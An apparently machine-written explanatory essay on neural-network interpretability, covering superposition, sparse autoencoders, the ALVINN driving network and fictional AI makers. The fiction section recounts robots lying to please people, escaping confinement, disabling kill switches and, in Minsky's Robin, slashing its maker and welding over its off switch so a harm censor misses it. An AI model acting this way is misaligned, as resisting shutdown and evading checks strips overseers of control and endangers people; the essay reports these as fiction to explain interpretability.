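# Can the inner workings of a trained AI system be read, and trusted to explain its behaviour?

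## What a trained network hides from its makers

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. The input may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output may represent a steering angle or the next word of an answer. Programmers write the procedure for the arithmetic, but they do not choose most of the numbers it uses. Training sets those numbers by trial and correction on a set of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks.

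Interpretability is research into what a trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Unlike brain scientists, interpretability researchers can print every number in the network at every step, change one, and run the network again. Even so, they usually cannot say why it answered as it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

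### Neurons, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron. The name comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, though modern language networks no longer draw on that biology (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A neuron in a program multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is relu, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a relu neuron with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of -1 computes relu(x1 + x2 - 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0.

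Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The numbers a network computes there for a particular input are its hidden state, which many papers call its activations. They are called hidden only because they are neither the input nor the output, not because anyone has concealed them.

The network's parameters are its weights and biases. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. A chatbot therefore has the same parameters whether the question is about Paris or income tax, but its hidden state differs from one question to the next.

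Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program runs the network on an example with a known right answer and measures the error in the output. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and the program nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that two hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, that the output is the first value minus 1.9 times the second, and that the right answer is 0. The output is 0.1, which is too high. Making the weight of -1.9 slightly more negative would lower the output, so the program moves that weight towards -2 and adjusts the others too. After enough of these steps on different examples, the network gives good answers, but nobody has written down what the second neuron is for.

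### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every position in the text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a stored list for the token at that position. Each layer then works on the residual stream in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. After that comes a block of ordinary neurons, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the residual stream before the layer:

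h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Barez and colleagues expand these two lines across all the model's layers. At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting lists plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream is convenient to read because it is a sum, so a researcher can split it into the contributions of the network's separate parts. But a researcher who knows that the MLP in layer 12 added a certain list of several thousand numbers would still have to work out what those numbers represent.

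### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Size is part of the difficulty, since large language models have billions of parameters. It is probably not the main part. A telephone directory is also large, and anyone can use it, because each entry has a name beside it and sits in a predictable place. The numbers in a network have no names beside them, and what the network has learned does not sit in one place per item. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, an article of 2016, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi makes the comparison with a brain: the first digit of your phone number is probably in there across a bunch of synapses, but no well-defined sequence of bits encodes it. A network likewise keeps what it has learned in the strengths of many connections at once. Nor does it help much to pick out one neuron and watch it, because a single neuron often responds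 to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. (The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by letting them overlap.)

Trusting a network because it passes its tests, as engineers trust many other things, assumes that it will behave the same way in use. According to Barez and colleagues, that depends on whether the network has learned the mechanism its makers wanted. Two models can agree on every test input even though one relies on robust properties of the input and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test.

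### Two networks that pass the same test

The task is to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on (1) and 0 if both are on or both are off (0). XOR is somewhat famous in the history of neural networks because a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute it, and one is enough, as the university course text *Breaking Through* explains. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden neurons, h1 and h2.

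Network A: h1 = relu(x1 + x2), h2 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1), output = h1 - 2h2.

Network B: h1 = relu(x1 - x2), h2 = relu(x2 - x1), output = h1 + h2.

| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden state (h1, h2) | A: output | B: hidden state (h1, h2) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

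The output columns are identical, so a tester who has only these four inputs and sees only the answers must score both networks as perfect. But their hidden states differ. Network A counts the inputs that are on. Its h1 is that count, its h2 is the excess over one, and its output is h1 minus twice h2, which brings a count of two back to 0. Network B compares the inputs instead. Its h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, its h2 is the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and its output is the distance between the two inputs. The two methods give the same output when every input is 0 or 1, because the count is then one exactly when the inputs differ.

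Now let the input be (2, 0). In network A, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 - 2 = 0. In network B, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the output is 2. If a 2 counts as "on", exactly one input is on and the right answer is 1, so network A's output is too low and network B's is too high. The networks also disagree on some smaller inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where network A gives 1 and network B gives 0.

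A tester could have found that the two networks behave differently by trying (2, 0), without looking inside them, but he would have needed a reason to choose that input. Somebody who has read the formulas knows that one network works from the sum and the other from the difference, so he can look for inputs where the two methods give different answers. The practical reason to read a network is that it helps testers choose which inputs to try, though they still need to run the tests.

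The example is also unrealistically easy. Each network has six weights and two biases. Unlike the numbers training produces, they are all whole numbers, picked by hand to keep the formulas readable.

### The network that steered by the grass

Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a neural network that could drive. He called it ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) and described it in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). A camera on the main test vehicle, a converted Chevy van, supplied an image that the program shrank to 30 by 32 pixels. These 960 inputs fed four hidden neurons, which fed 30 output neurons, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 3,994 weights, according to Interactive Systems Labs' lecture slides, *ALVINN*. A person drove for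 a few minutes while the training program adjusted the weights until the network's steering matched the driver's.

The network drove well. On a 140-metre stretch of single-lane road, at five miles an hour, it kept the van an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre, compared with 5.7 for the human driver. According to a library's description of the book edition, Pomerleau's *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1993), the system also drove 21.2 miles of highway in traffic without interruption.

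Pomerleau recalled, according to Scientific American, that one day in 1991 the vehicle was approaching a bridge when it suddenly swerved, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. His thesis measures the same kind of fault. He took a network trained on less than two miles of highway and tested it on 180 images, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left where the training images had shown grass. On those 32, its average steering error was more than double its average for the whole set. He writes that the network would have driven off the road on that stretch if left to steer by itself.

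To explain the fault, he drew each hidden neuron's 960 weights from the image as a grid, with white squares for positive weights, black for negative and grey for those close to zero. The heavy weights were in the upper corners, at the edges of the scene, and the network made little use of the centre and bottom, where the road was. The upper left corner had shown only the grass verge throughout the training drive. The grass appeared as a dark triangle that grew as the van drifted left, so its size was an excellent guide to how far to steer right. Training had found a rule that fitted every example but depended on this triangle, which was absent on a bridge or beside a guardrail.

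This is the same situation as with networks A and B, but on a real road. The rules "steer by the lane markings" and "steer by the grass" gave the same answers on the training stretch, and nothing in the driver's example favoured the markings.

Pomerleau needed the training data and the network's driving errors, as well as its weights, to diagnose the problem. According to the later article, he found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. The weights showed that the upper corners mattered, but to identify grass as the reason, he also had to know what the training images had in those corners.

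The standard remedy for a network that relied on accidental features of its training images was to add random speckle to them. When Pomerleau tried this, the steering got worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but not the big dark triangle of grass. So he instead painted solid patches into the images, mostly towards the upper corners, to imitate temporary features such as guardrails and passing cars. The network then steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest.

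A central claim of Pomerleau's thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and this evidence supports it. He also acknowledged that the weight pictures showed little in other cases. One hidden neuron looked like a detector for the left edge of the road, but it also had a column of heavy weights on the far right that this interpretation did not explain. He concluded that such pictures give only "a gross explanation" of what a neuron does. They could also hide a serious fault. He trained one network on a road without any left turns, and its weights looked unremarkable even though it could not steer left.

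A different procedure, which he called sensitivity analysis, exposed that fault. He fed the network images of roads at many positions and headings, recorded each hidden neuron's value every time, and multiplied it by that neuron's weight to the correct output. The product measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards the right answer. For the network without left turns, the total push towards the correct output was strongly negative whenever the correct turn was left. In another network, which worked properly, two of the four hidden neurons pushed against the correct output on almost every road. He ran the same calculation for a wrong output and found that these two neurons were suppressing the wrong answers, so what had looked like a defect was not one.

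Even a network with four hidden neurons and fewer than four thousand weights needed a purpose-built method, which worked only because Pomerleau knew what to vary. For a road, the obvious choices are position and heading. He expected the choice to be harder for speech or handwriting, where the absolute position of a feature matters less than how features relate to one another. Nobody has a list of what to vary for a model that answers questions on any subject.

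## What the maker claims to know: prediction, explanation and control

A maker who says he understands his machine may mean that he can predict what it will do, explain why it did something, or control it. These claims are easy to confuse. Novelists and film-makers distinguished them long before anyone trained a large network, usually by portraying a maker who had one kind of knowledge and assumed it gave him the others.

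### Makers in fiction

In Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android called Hadaly for Lord Ewald, who loves a woman's looks but cannot bear her conversation. Phonographs inside Hadaly play lines that Edison has recorded in advance. Ewald objects that a recording cannot answer whatever he happens to say. Edison replies that most conversation consists of stock phrases, and that Ewald will find a meaning in whatever he hears. Few makers could be better placed to predict what their machine will say, since Edison has the full list of its lines. Yet by the end a spirit named Sowana inhabits the android, and Edison admits that he does not know who she is. He had assumed that the recordings were the only source of Hadaly's speech. Even without the spirit, a machine that plays back recorded lines cannot properly answer a question its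 maker did not think of. Its maker could instead build it to work out its own answers, but would then have no list of what it will say.

Isaac Asimov's robots work out their answers within built-in laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot called Herbie leaves the factory able to read minds, and his makers never find the step in his assembly that caused this. Herbie falsely tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that a colleague loves her, and tells a mathematician, also falsely, that he is about to become director. Calvin works out the reason from Herbie's conduct. He can perceive hurt feelings and counts them as harm, so he tells people what they would like to hear. His makers had assumed that harm meant bodily harm. The explanation also gives Calvin a crude sort of control. She presses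 Herbie with a question that will hurt someone whether he answers it or not, and he breaks down.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows a worse failure by the makers, because they know exactly what they changed. They have built a few robots without the First Law's clause about inaction. An angry physicist tells one to get lost, and it hides among 62 robots that look the same and have the full law. Calvin interviews all 63 and learns nothing. She drops a weight towards a man, expecting the altered robot to hang back, but every robot leaps to save him. She repeats the test with a supposedly deadly electric barrier in the way, and no robot moves, because the hidden one has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way saves nobody. Calvin finally identifies it because it has learned to tell harmless infrared from lethal gamma rays and the others have not. When she announces gamma rays but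 uses infrared, it alone gets up. The difference the makers knew about inside the robot did not show up in its conduct as they had assumed it would, at least while it had orders to stay hidden.

In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), holidaymakers shoot lifelike robots for fun. As breakdowns spread through the resort, the technicians' chief supervisor tells his colleagues that other computers designed some of the machines, and adds, "We don't know exactly how they work." The managers keep the resort open, assuming they can do without an explanation as long as they keep control through nightly repairs and a power supply they can cut. When the robots start killing guests, the technicians cut the power. The robots keep running on stored charge, and the technicians suffocate behind electric doors that no longer open.

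Nathan, the inventor in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), is much better at prediction. He has locked up an android, Ava, and invited a young programmer, Caleb, supposedly to judge whether she is conscious. The real test is whether she will use Caleb to escape, and Nathan expects her to try. He overhears their plan for Caleb to get him drunk and reprogram the locks that night, so he stays sober and thinks he has won. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan was listening and changed the locks the day before. Nathan correctly predicted what Ava would attempt, but wrongly assumed that the plan had not yet been carried out. Ava kills him on her way out.

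The most useful example of a maker here is Brian, a programmer in two chapters that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote for *The Turing Option*, his novel with Harry Harrison (Minsky 1992). Harrison and the publisher's editor cut the chapters because they slowed the story. In them, Brian repairs a robot called Robin by reading a trace of its computations after every failure. When asked for "a few" sheets of paper, Robin proposes to bring 99. According to the trace, it reasoned that 5 is close to 4, 6 is close to 5, and so on, stopping only at 100, which it has on file as an example of "many". When Brian forbids the robot to repeat itself, it can no longer walk across the room, because every step has to differ from the one before. Later he finds that one managing program takes up nearly all of Robin's time, but when he limits each manager to one per cent, that program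 makes 99 copies of itself.

The failures get worse. When Brian reaches for the off switch during a chess game, Robin slashes his arm, because it cannot play chess if it is switched off. Brian installs a censor to block harmful actions. Robin then welds a plate over the switch and wires the switch to a high voltage, which the censor allows because it cannot detect the switch behind the plate. Brian can nearly always explain the last failure, but he never predicts the next one. Eventually he cannot explain one either, because the trace is too complicated for him to follow. Robin finally erases its own memory because any file in it might cause someone pain, which is the same problem Herbie had.

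These stories are not evidence about real machines. Fiction depends on conflict and exaggerates existing worries, as Kopka and Schaffeld (2020) note in *Turing's Missing Algorithm*, so novels are seldom about a maker whose robot behaves as expected. In the novel they study, Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), for example, an android's owner and the owner's girlfriend appear to choose its character from the settings in the manual, but the android, Adam, later disables his own kill switch. Fictional androids also tend to be opaque for different reasons than real systems. Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, makes this criticism of Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Klara is hard to know in the way a person is, and she often explains herself, whereas a trained network is hard to know because the patterns it has learned do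 not translate easily into rules that a human can follow.

Walton borrows a distinction from Jenna Burrell that fits the fictional cases fairly well. An algorithm can be opaque because a company or state keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the training, or because of the nature and scale of machine learning. Hadaly is opaque to Ewald because he is not an engineer. The machines in *Westworld* are opaque to the engineers themselves, and publishing the blueprints would not help.

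### One boiler, three people

A person can predict, explain or control a system without being able to do the other two. A tenant in a block of flats has lived with her boiler for years and can predict that the pipes will bang at ten to six every morning. She does not know why they do, and the controls are in a locked cupboard. When the boiler cuts out one night, a repairman finds a flake of rust stuck in a valve and can explain the failure completely. He cannot predict when the next flake will come loose, and he cannot prevent it while the building keeps its old pipes. The caretaker has control, because he has the key to the cupboard and can turn the boiler off whenever he likes. But he lives across town, has never heard the pipes and has never looked inside the boiler, so he can neither predict the banging nor explain the failure.

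Prediction, explanation and control are not completely separate. The caretaker has to make a small prediction, that the boiler will stop when he turns the switch. Control also comes in degrees. He can stop the boiler, but he would need to know something about pipes to make it heat the flat without the banging. Nathan resembles the tenant, and Brian resembles the repairman. The staff of *Westworld* had only the caretaker's sort of control, so they had no alternative when the switch failed.

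### The argument from Lovelace to Samuel

Ada Lovelace gave the maker's claim its classic form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She had good grounds for this, because in the same note she set out how the engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many areas of mathematics. Her scheme needs 25 operation cards, and a table shows what each column of the engine would hold at each stage. That is about as complete an explanation as a maker can have, but she did not claim to know the results beforehand. Elsewhere in the notes she remarked that one could invent arbitrary formulae, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining,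 though she expected little from this beyond amusement. Her claim was about instruction, which is a form of control, though later readers turned it into a claim about prediction.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered the version of Lovelace's objection that concerns prediction, which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated carelessly. He attributed the objection to the false assumption, which he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone who knows every card in Lovelace's scheme may still have to run the engine, or do its work by hand, to find the next number.

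Turing also gave a contrary example. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Turing could explain every reply because he had written the program, but an observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not work out the rule behind them. The example shows that a long record of behaviour may not help anyone predict the next case, even when the program is tiny. Its implications are limited, though, since Turing presumably wrote the program to be baffling and most useful machines behave more regularly.

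A programmer wrote all the instructions in both of these examples. Turing thought that the maker of a learning machine would be in a different position. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He pointed out that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so the pupil has to come up with the rest. Turing expected that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Like the tenant, Turing's teacher can predict some of the behaviour but explain hardly any of it, and the same is true of somebody who trains a language model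 now.

Ten years later the dispute had moved on to control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He worried that if the rules for winning a war game differ from what a country wants, a machine that has learned from the game may recommend a policy that wins on points and destroys the country. He also worried that people might be able to understand everything a machine does, given enough time, but still be too slow to interfere.

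Wiener's examples included a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel replied a few months later in *Science*, where Wiener's article had appeared. He argued that a machine is not a genie and that everything that comes out of it was put in by someone. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

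Samuel's program partly supports his reply to Wiener. It scored a board position as a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had, and adjusted the weights as it played. Samuel had supplied the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves. His reply explains well where the program's behaviour came from. But Wiener had asked whether anyone could foresee the behaviour in time to step in, and even a complete account of its origins does not guarantee that. The reply also fits modern networks less well, because their makers do not choose the features either.

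### Two kinds of faithfulness

If the makers did not put the method in, they have to discover it, and they need a way to tell a true account of it from a plausible one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's steps. More exactly, let E be an explanation of a model M, and let D be the range of inputs on which someone wants to explain M's behaviour. For each layer i, E implies a hidden state sᵢ, and the model has an actual hidden state xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer for inputs from D.

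The two small networks that compute XOR show the difference. Suppose someone says that network B, which compares its inputs, counts them as network A does. This explanation gives the right output on all four test inputs, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But its steps match network B's on only two of the four. For the input (1, 1) it implies the hidden state (2, 1), but network B has (0, 0). For (0, 1) it implies (1, 0), but network B has (0, 1). If D also includes (2, 0), the outputs disagree on that input too.

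Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) write in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that methods aimed at behavioural faithfulness address why a model made a particular decision, while explanatory faithfulness concerns how it solves a whole class of problems. This seems to credit behavioural faithfulness with too much, because the counting story gives the wrong reason why network B outputs 0 for (1, 1).

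They have a stronger case against comparing layer by layer. The same computation can occupy more or fewer layers, and some mechanisms span several, so a layer is not always a sensible unit to explain. They ask instead that the explanation of each component be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what the component does, to within a chosen tolerance ε. If f is the function the component computes and f* is the function rebuilt from the explanation, the distance between f and f* must be at most ε. This rules out explaining a component as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component and therefore uninformative.

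The choice of ε depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a more precise account than monitoring or steering a model does.

Only the claim to explain always needs explanatory faithfulness. For prediction, if the inputs resemble those already tested, a summary with behavioural faithfulness is enough, and so is a good track record with no explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that people trust in this way to an oracle. If the inputs are unfamiliar, past agreement in outputs is weaker support, as (2, 0) shows, and knowing the steps becomes useful. What control requires depends on the intervention. Switching off a server requires neither kind of faithfulness, but an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour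 by changing the network's insides, without affecting other behaviours, needs explanatory faithfulness at least for the steps that produce that behaviour.

A faithful explanation of a network does not guarantee that researchers can predict or control it. They already know a network's arithmetic exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is not obvious how to get from that knowledge to predicting and controlling what the network does. An explanation has to compress the arithmetic into something a person can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic explanations cover the model, but the model acts in the world as part of a system. That system may include tools, search procedures and other models, so a faithful account of one network can miss behaviour that arises from the combination.

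### What people want from interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had complained years earlier that papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that an ordinary test needs only the model's predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also demands an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. In the literature he found that people wanted different things: grounds for trust, hints about causes in the world, assurance that a model would keep working in new conditions, information to help a human decide, and a check on fairness.

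Trust alone can mean several things. If it means only confidence that the model will perform well, then accuracy is enough and interpretation adds nothing. It may also mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Lipton suggests that nothing is lost by relying on a model that makes mistakes only where people do too, while one that fails on cases people find easy may always need human supervision.

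Lipton also distinguishes transparency, which is about how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is about what else users can learn from the model. Transparency might mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. A post-hoc explanation might be a sentence, a highlighted picture or a list of similar cases. It can help without describing the mechanism, as when a diagnostic program shows a doctor earlier patients who resemble the present one. But if designers tune explanations until users like them, the results may be plausible and false. Lipton notes that people also give such explanations, and cites reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

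His best example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which estimated the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die. It gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital records because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would get less care and the prediction would stop being true. A test on more records from the same hospital would not have revealed this danger, but somebody who saw how the model treated asthma and knew how the hospital treated asthmatics could have noticed it.

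## Choose what to read: neurons, directions or learned features

To check whether an explanation follows a network's own steps, a researcher has to choose the units in which to describe those steps. Neurons are the obvious choice, because the network is already divided into them. Another option is a direction, a fixed pattern across many numbers of the hidden state, which a researcher reads by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. She can also train a second network to find thousands or millions of directions, called learned features. Researchers began with neurons, largely gave them up for learned features around 2023, and spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether that had been a mistake.

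### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a network that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied its neurons one at a time, largely by looking at the pictures that raised each neuron's value the most. Some were easy to name, such as those for curves at a particular angle. But in *Zoom In* (2020) they described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic.

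This made it hard to trace how the network works. If a later neuron puts a heavy weight on the cat-and-car neuron, a researcher can't tell from the weight whether the connection matters for cats or for cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The same article reported that InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars quite reliably, but that its signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons to save space, and they called this superposition. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), polysemantic neurons then became a serious barrier to explaining the network neuron by neuron.

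Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. A network with two neurons might store one feature along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, -0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But because the directions are at right angles, a researcher who reads along them instead of neuron by neuron recovers each feature exactly. Superposition is harder to read because there are more features than neurons, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

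### Three features in two numbers

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do learn overlapping directions when that helps them. The simplest case has three features and a hidden state of only two numbers. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (-0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (-0.5, -0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the hidden state is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. To read feature i, the network multiplies each number in h by the matching number in vᵢ and adds the products. The same calculation on two directions gives 1 if they are the same and -0.5 if they are different. A relu then sets any negative reading to 0.

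| Active features | Hidden state | Readout | After relu |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, -0.5, -0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, -1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. When two are active, the network outputs each at half its strength. When all three are active, they cancel, so the output is the same as when none are.

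So the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, and the network can represent a third feature with few errors. If each is active half the time, four in seven of those inputs produce errors. Most things a language model might represent are rare in this sense, since few sentences are about Bengali or pool tables, and even fewer are about both.

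Packing in more features can make an inactive feature look active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". Suppose the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. If two features that are not neighbours are both active, each reads out at only 0.19, while the inactive one between them reads out at 0.62. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for very many directions that barely overlap.

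### A second network to undo the overlap

If a network does store features this way, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes a hidden state x from the model under study, turns it into a much longer list f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = relu(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction, and each entry of f is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of biases to make this loss small:

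loss = ‖x - x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active features. The directions must have a length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening its direction to match. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another model has to name them afterwards from the inputs that activate them.

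In the example with three features, an autoencoder with the right three directions rebuilds the hidden state perfectly when one feature is active. When two are active, it computes f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds a state half as long as the true one. So the autoencoder, like the network, relies on features rarely being active together.

The early results were encouraging. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split its activity into 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Human raters could usually make sense of the features, but the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In 2024 a larger team at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs,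 and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that the method also separated some of that model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Olah, by then at Anthropic, said that superposition had become primarily an engineering problem.

Practical tests went less well. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise messages with harmful intent, then tested them on kinds of message that were absent from the training data. A simple classifier on the raw hidden state was nearly perfect, and classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on unfamiliar messages. The team had hoped that using a few meaningful features would help with new cases, because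 the classifier would be less likely to rely on an accidental pattern in the training data, as Pomerleau's network did with the grass. They then gave this line of research a lower priority.

That is a fair test of finding something researchers can already label. The simple classifier had labelled examples of exactly what it was supposed to find, which a researcher doesn't have when looking for something nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for that kind of exploring. But they leave out part of the hidden state, and they produce tidy-looking features even from networks with random weights, so a tidy feature is weak evidence that the model uses it.

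Some researchers also doubted that a complete list of features would be a complete account of a model. The method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* states as the proposal that concepts are straight-line directions in the hidden state. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that many of the directions might still mean nothing in particular to a person. Some concepts also do not fit a single direction. In May 2026 the interpretability startup Goodfire published *the world inside neural networks*, which collects cases where models arrange the days of the week or the months in a loop. If the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle, reading along the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A separate feature for each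 day would tell them apart, but the list of features would not show that the days come in an order.

### Cammarata goes back to the neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people who found the cat-and-car neuron, withdrew the conclusion he had helped draw from it. He had by then moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called a working hypothesis, argued that researchers had misread their own evidence and that a network's neurons are mostly readable as they are.

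He had gone back to the pictures that activated the famous neuron and asked what they had in common. He says he saw almost at once that they all contain a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does a car seen from the front at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and round shapes lower its value. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each for a pose or outline that cars, dogs and other objects share.

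Any two things have something in common, so a shared property found afterwards is weak evidence by itself. The V shape is a better explanation because it rules things out and also covers flames and pool tables, which "cat" and "car" would not predict. It may still be incomplete. If a cat's face raises the neuron's value much more than a bare V does, the neuron is still partly a cat detector. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

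He also retracted the claim that a car feature was stored across the dog neurons. Superposition would require some later neuron to recover "car" from that combination, and he now says that none does. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second example of the right form.

His alternative is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to patterns related to the one it already detects, and each new pattern may lead to others. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the mixture arbitrary. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. When he decoded the strings, he found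 words containing "pr", and the Bengali had a similar connection. He concludes that polysemanticity often reflects the observer's understanding more than the neuron itself.

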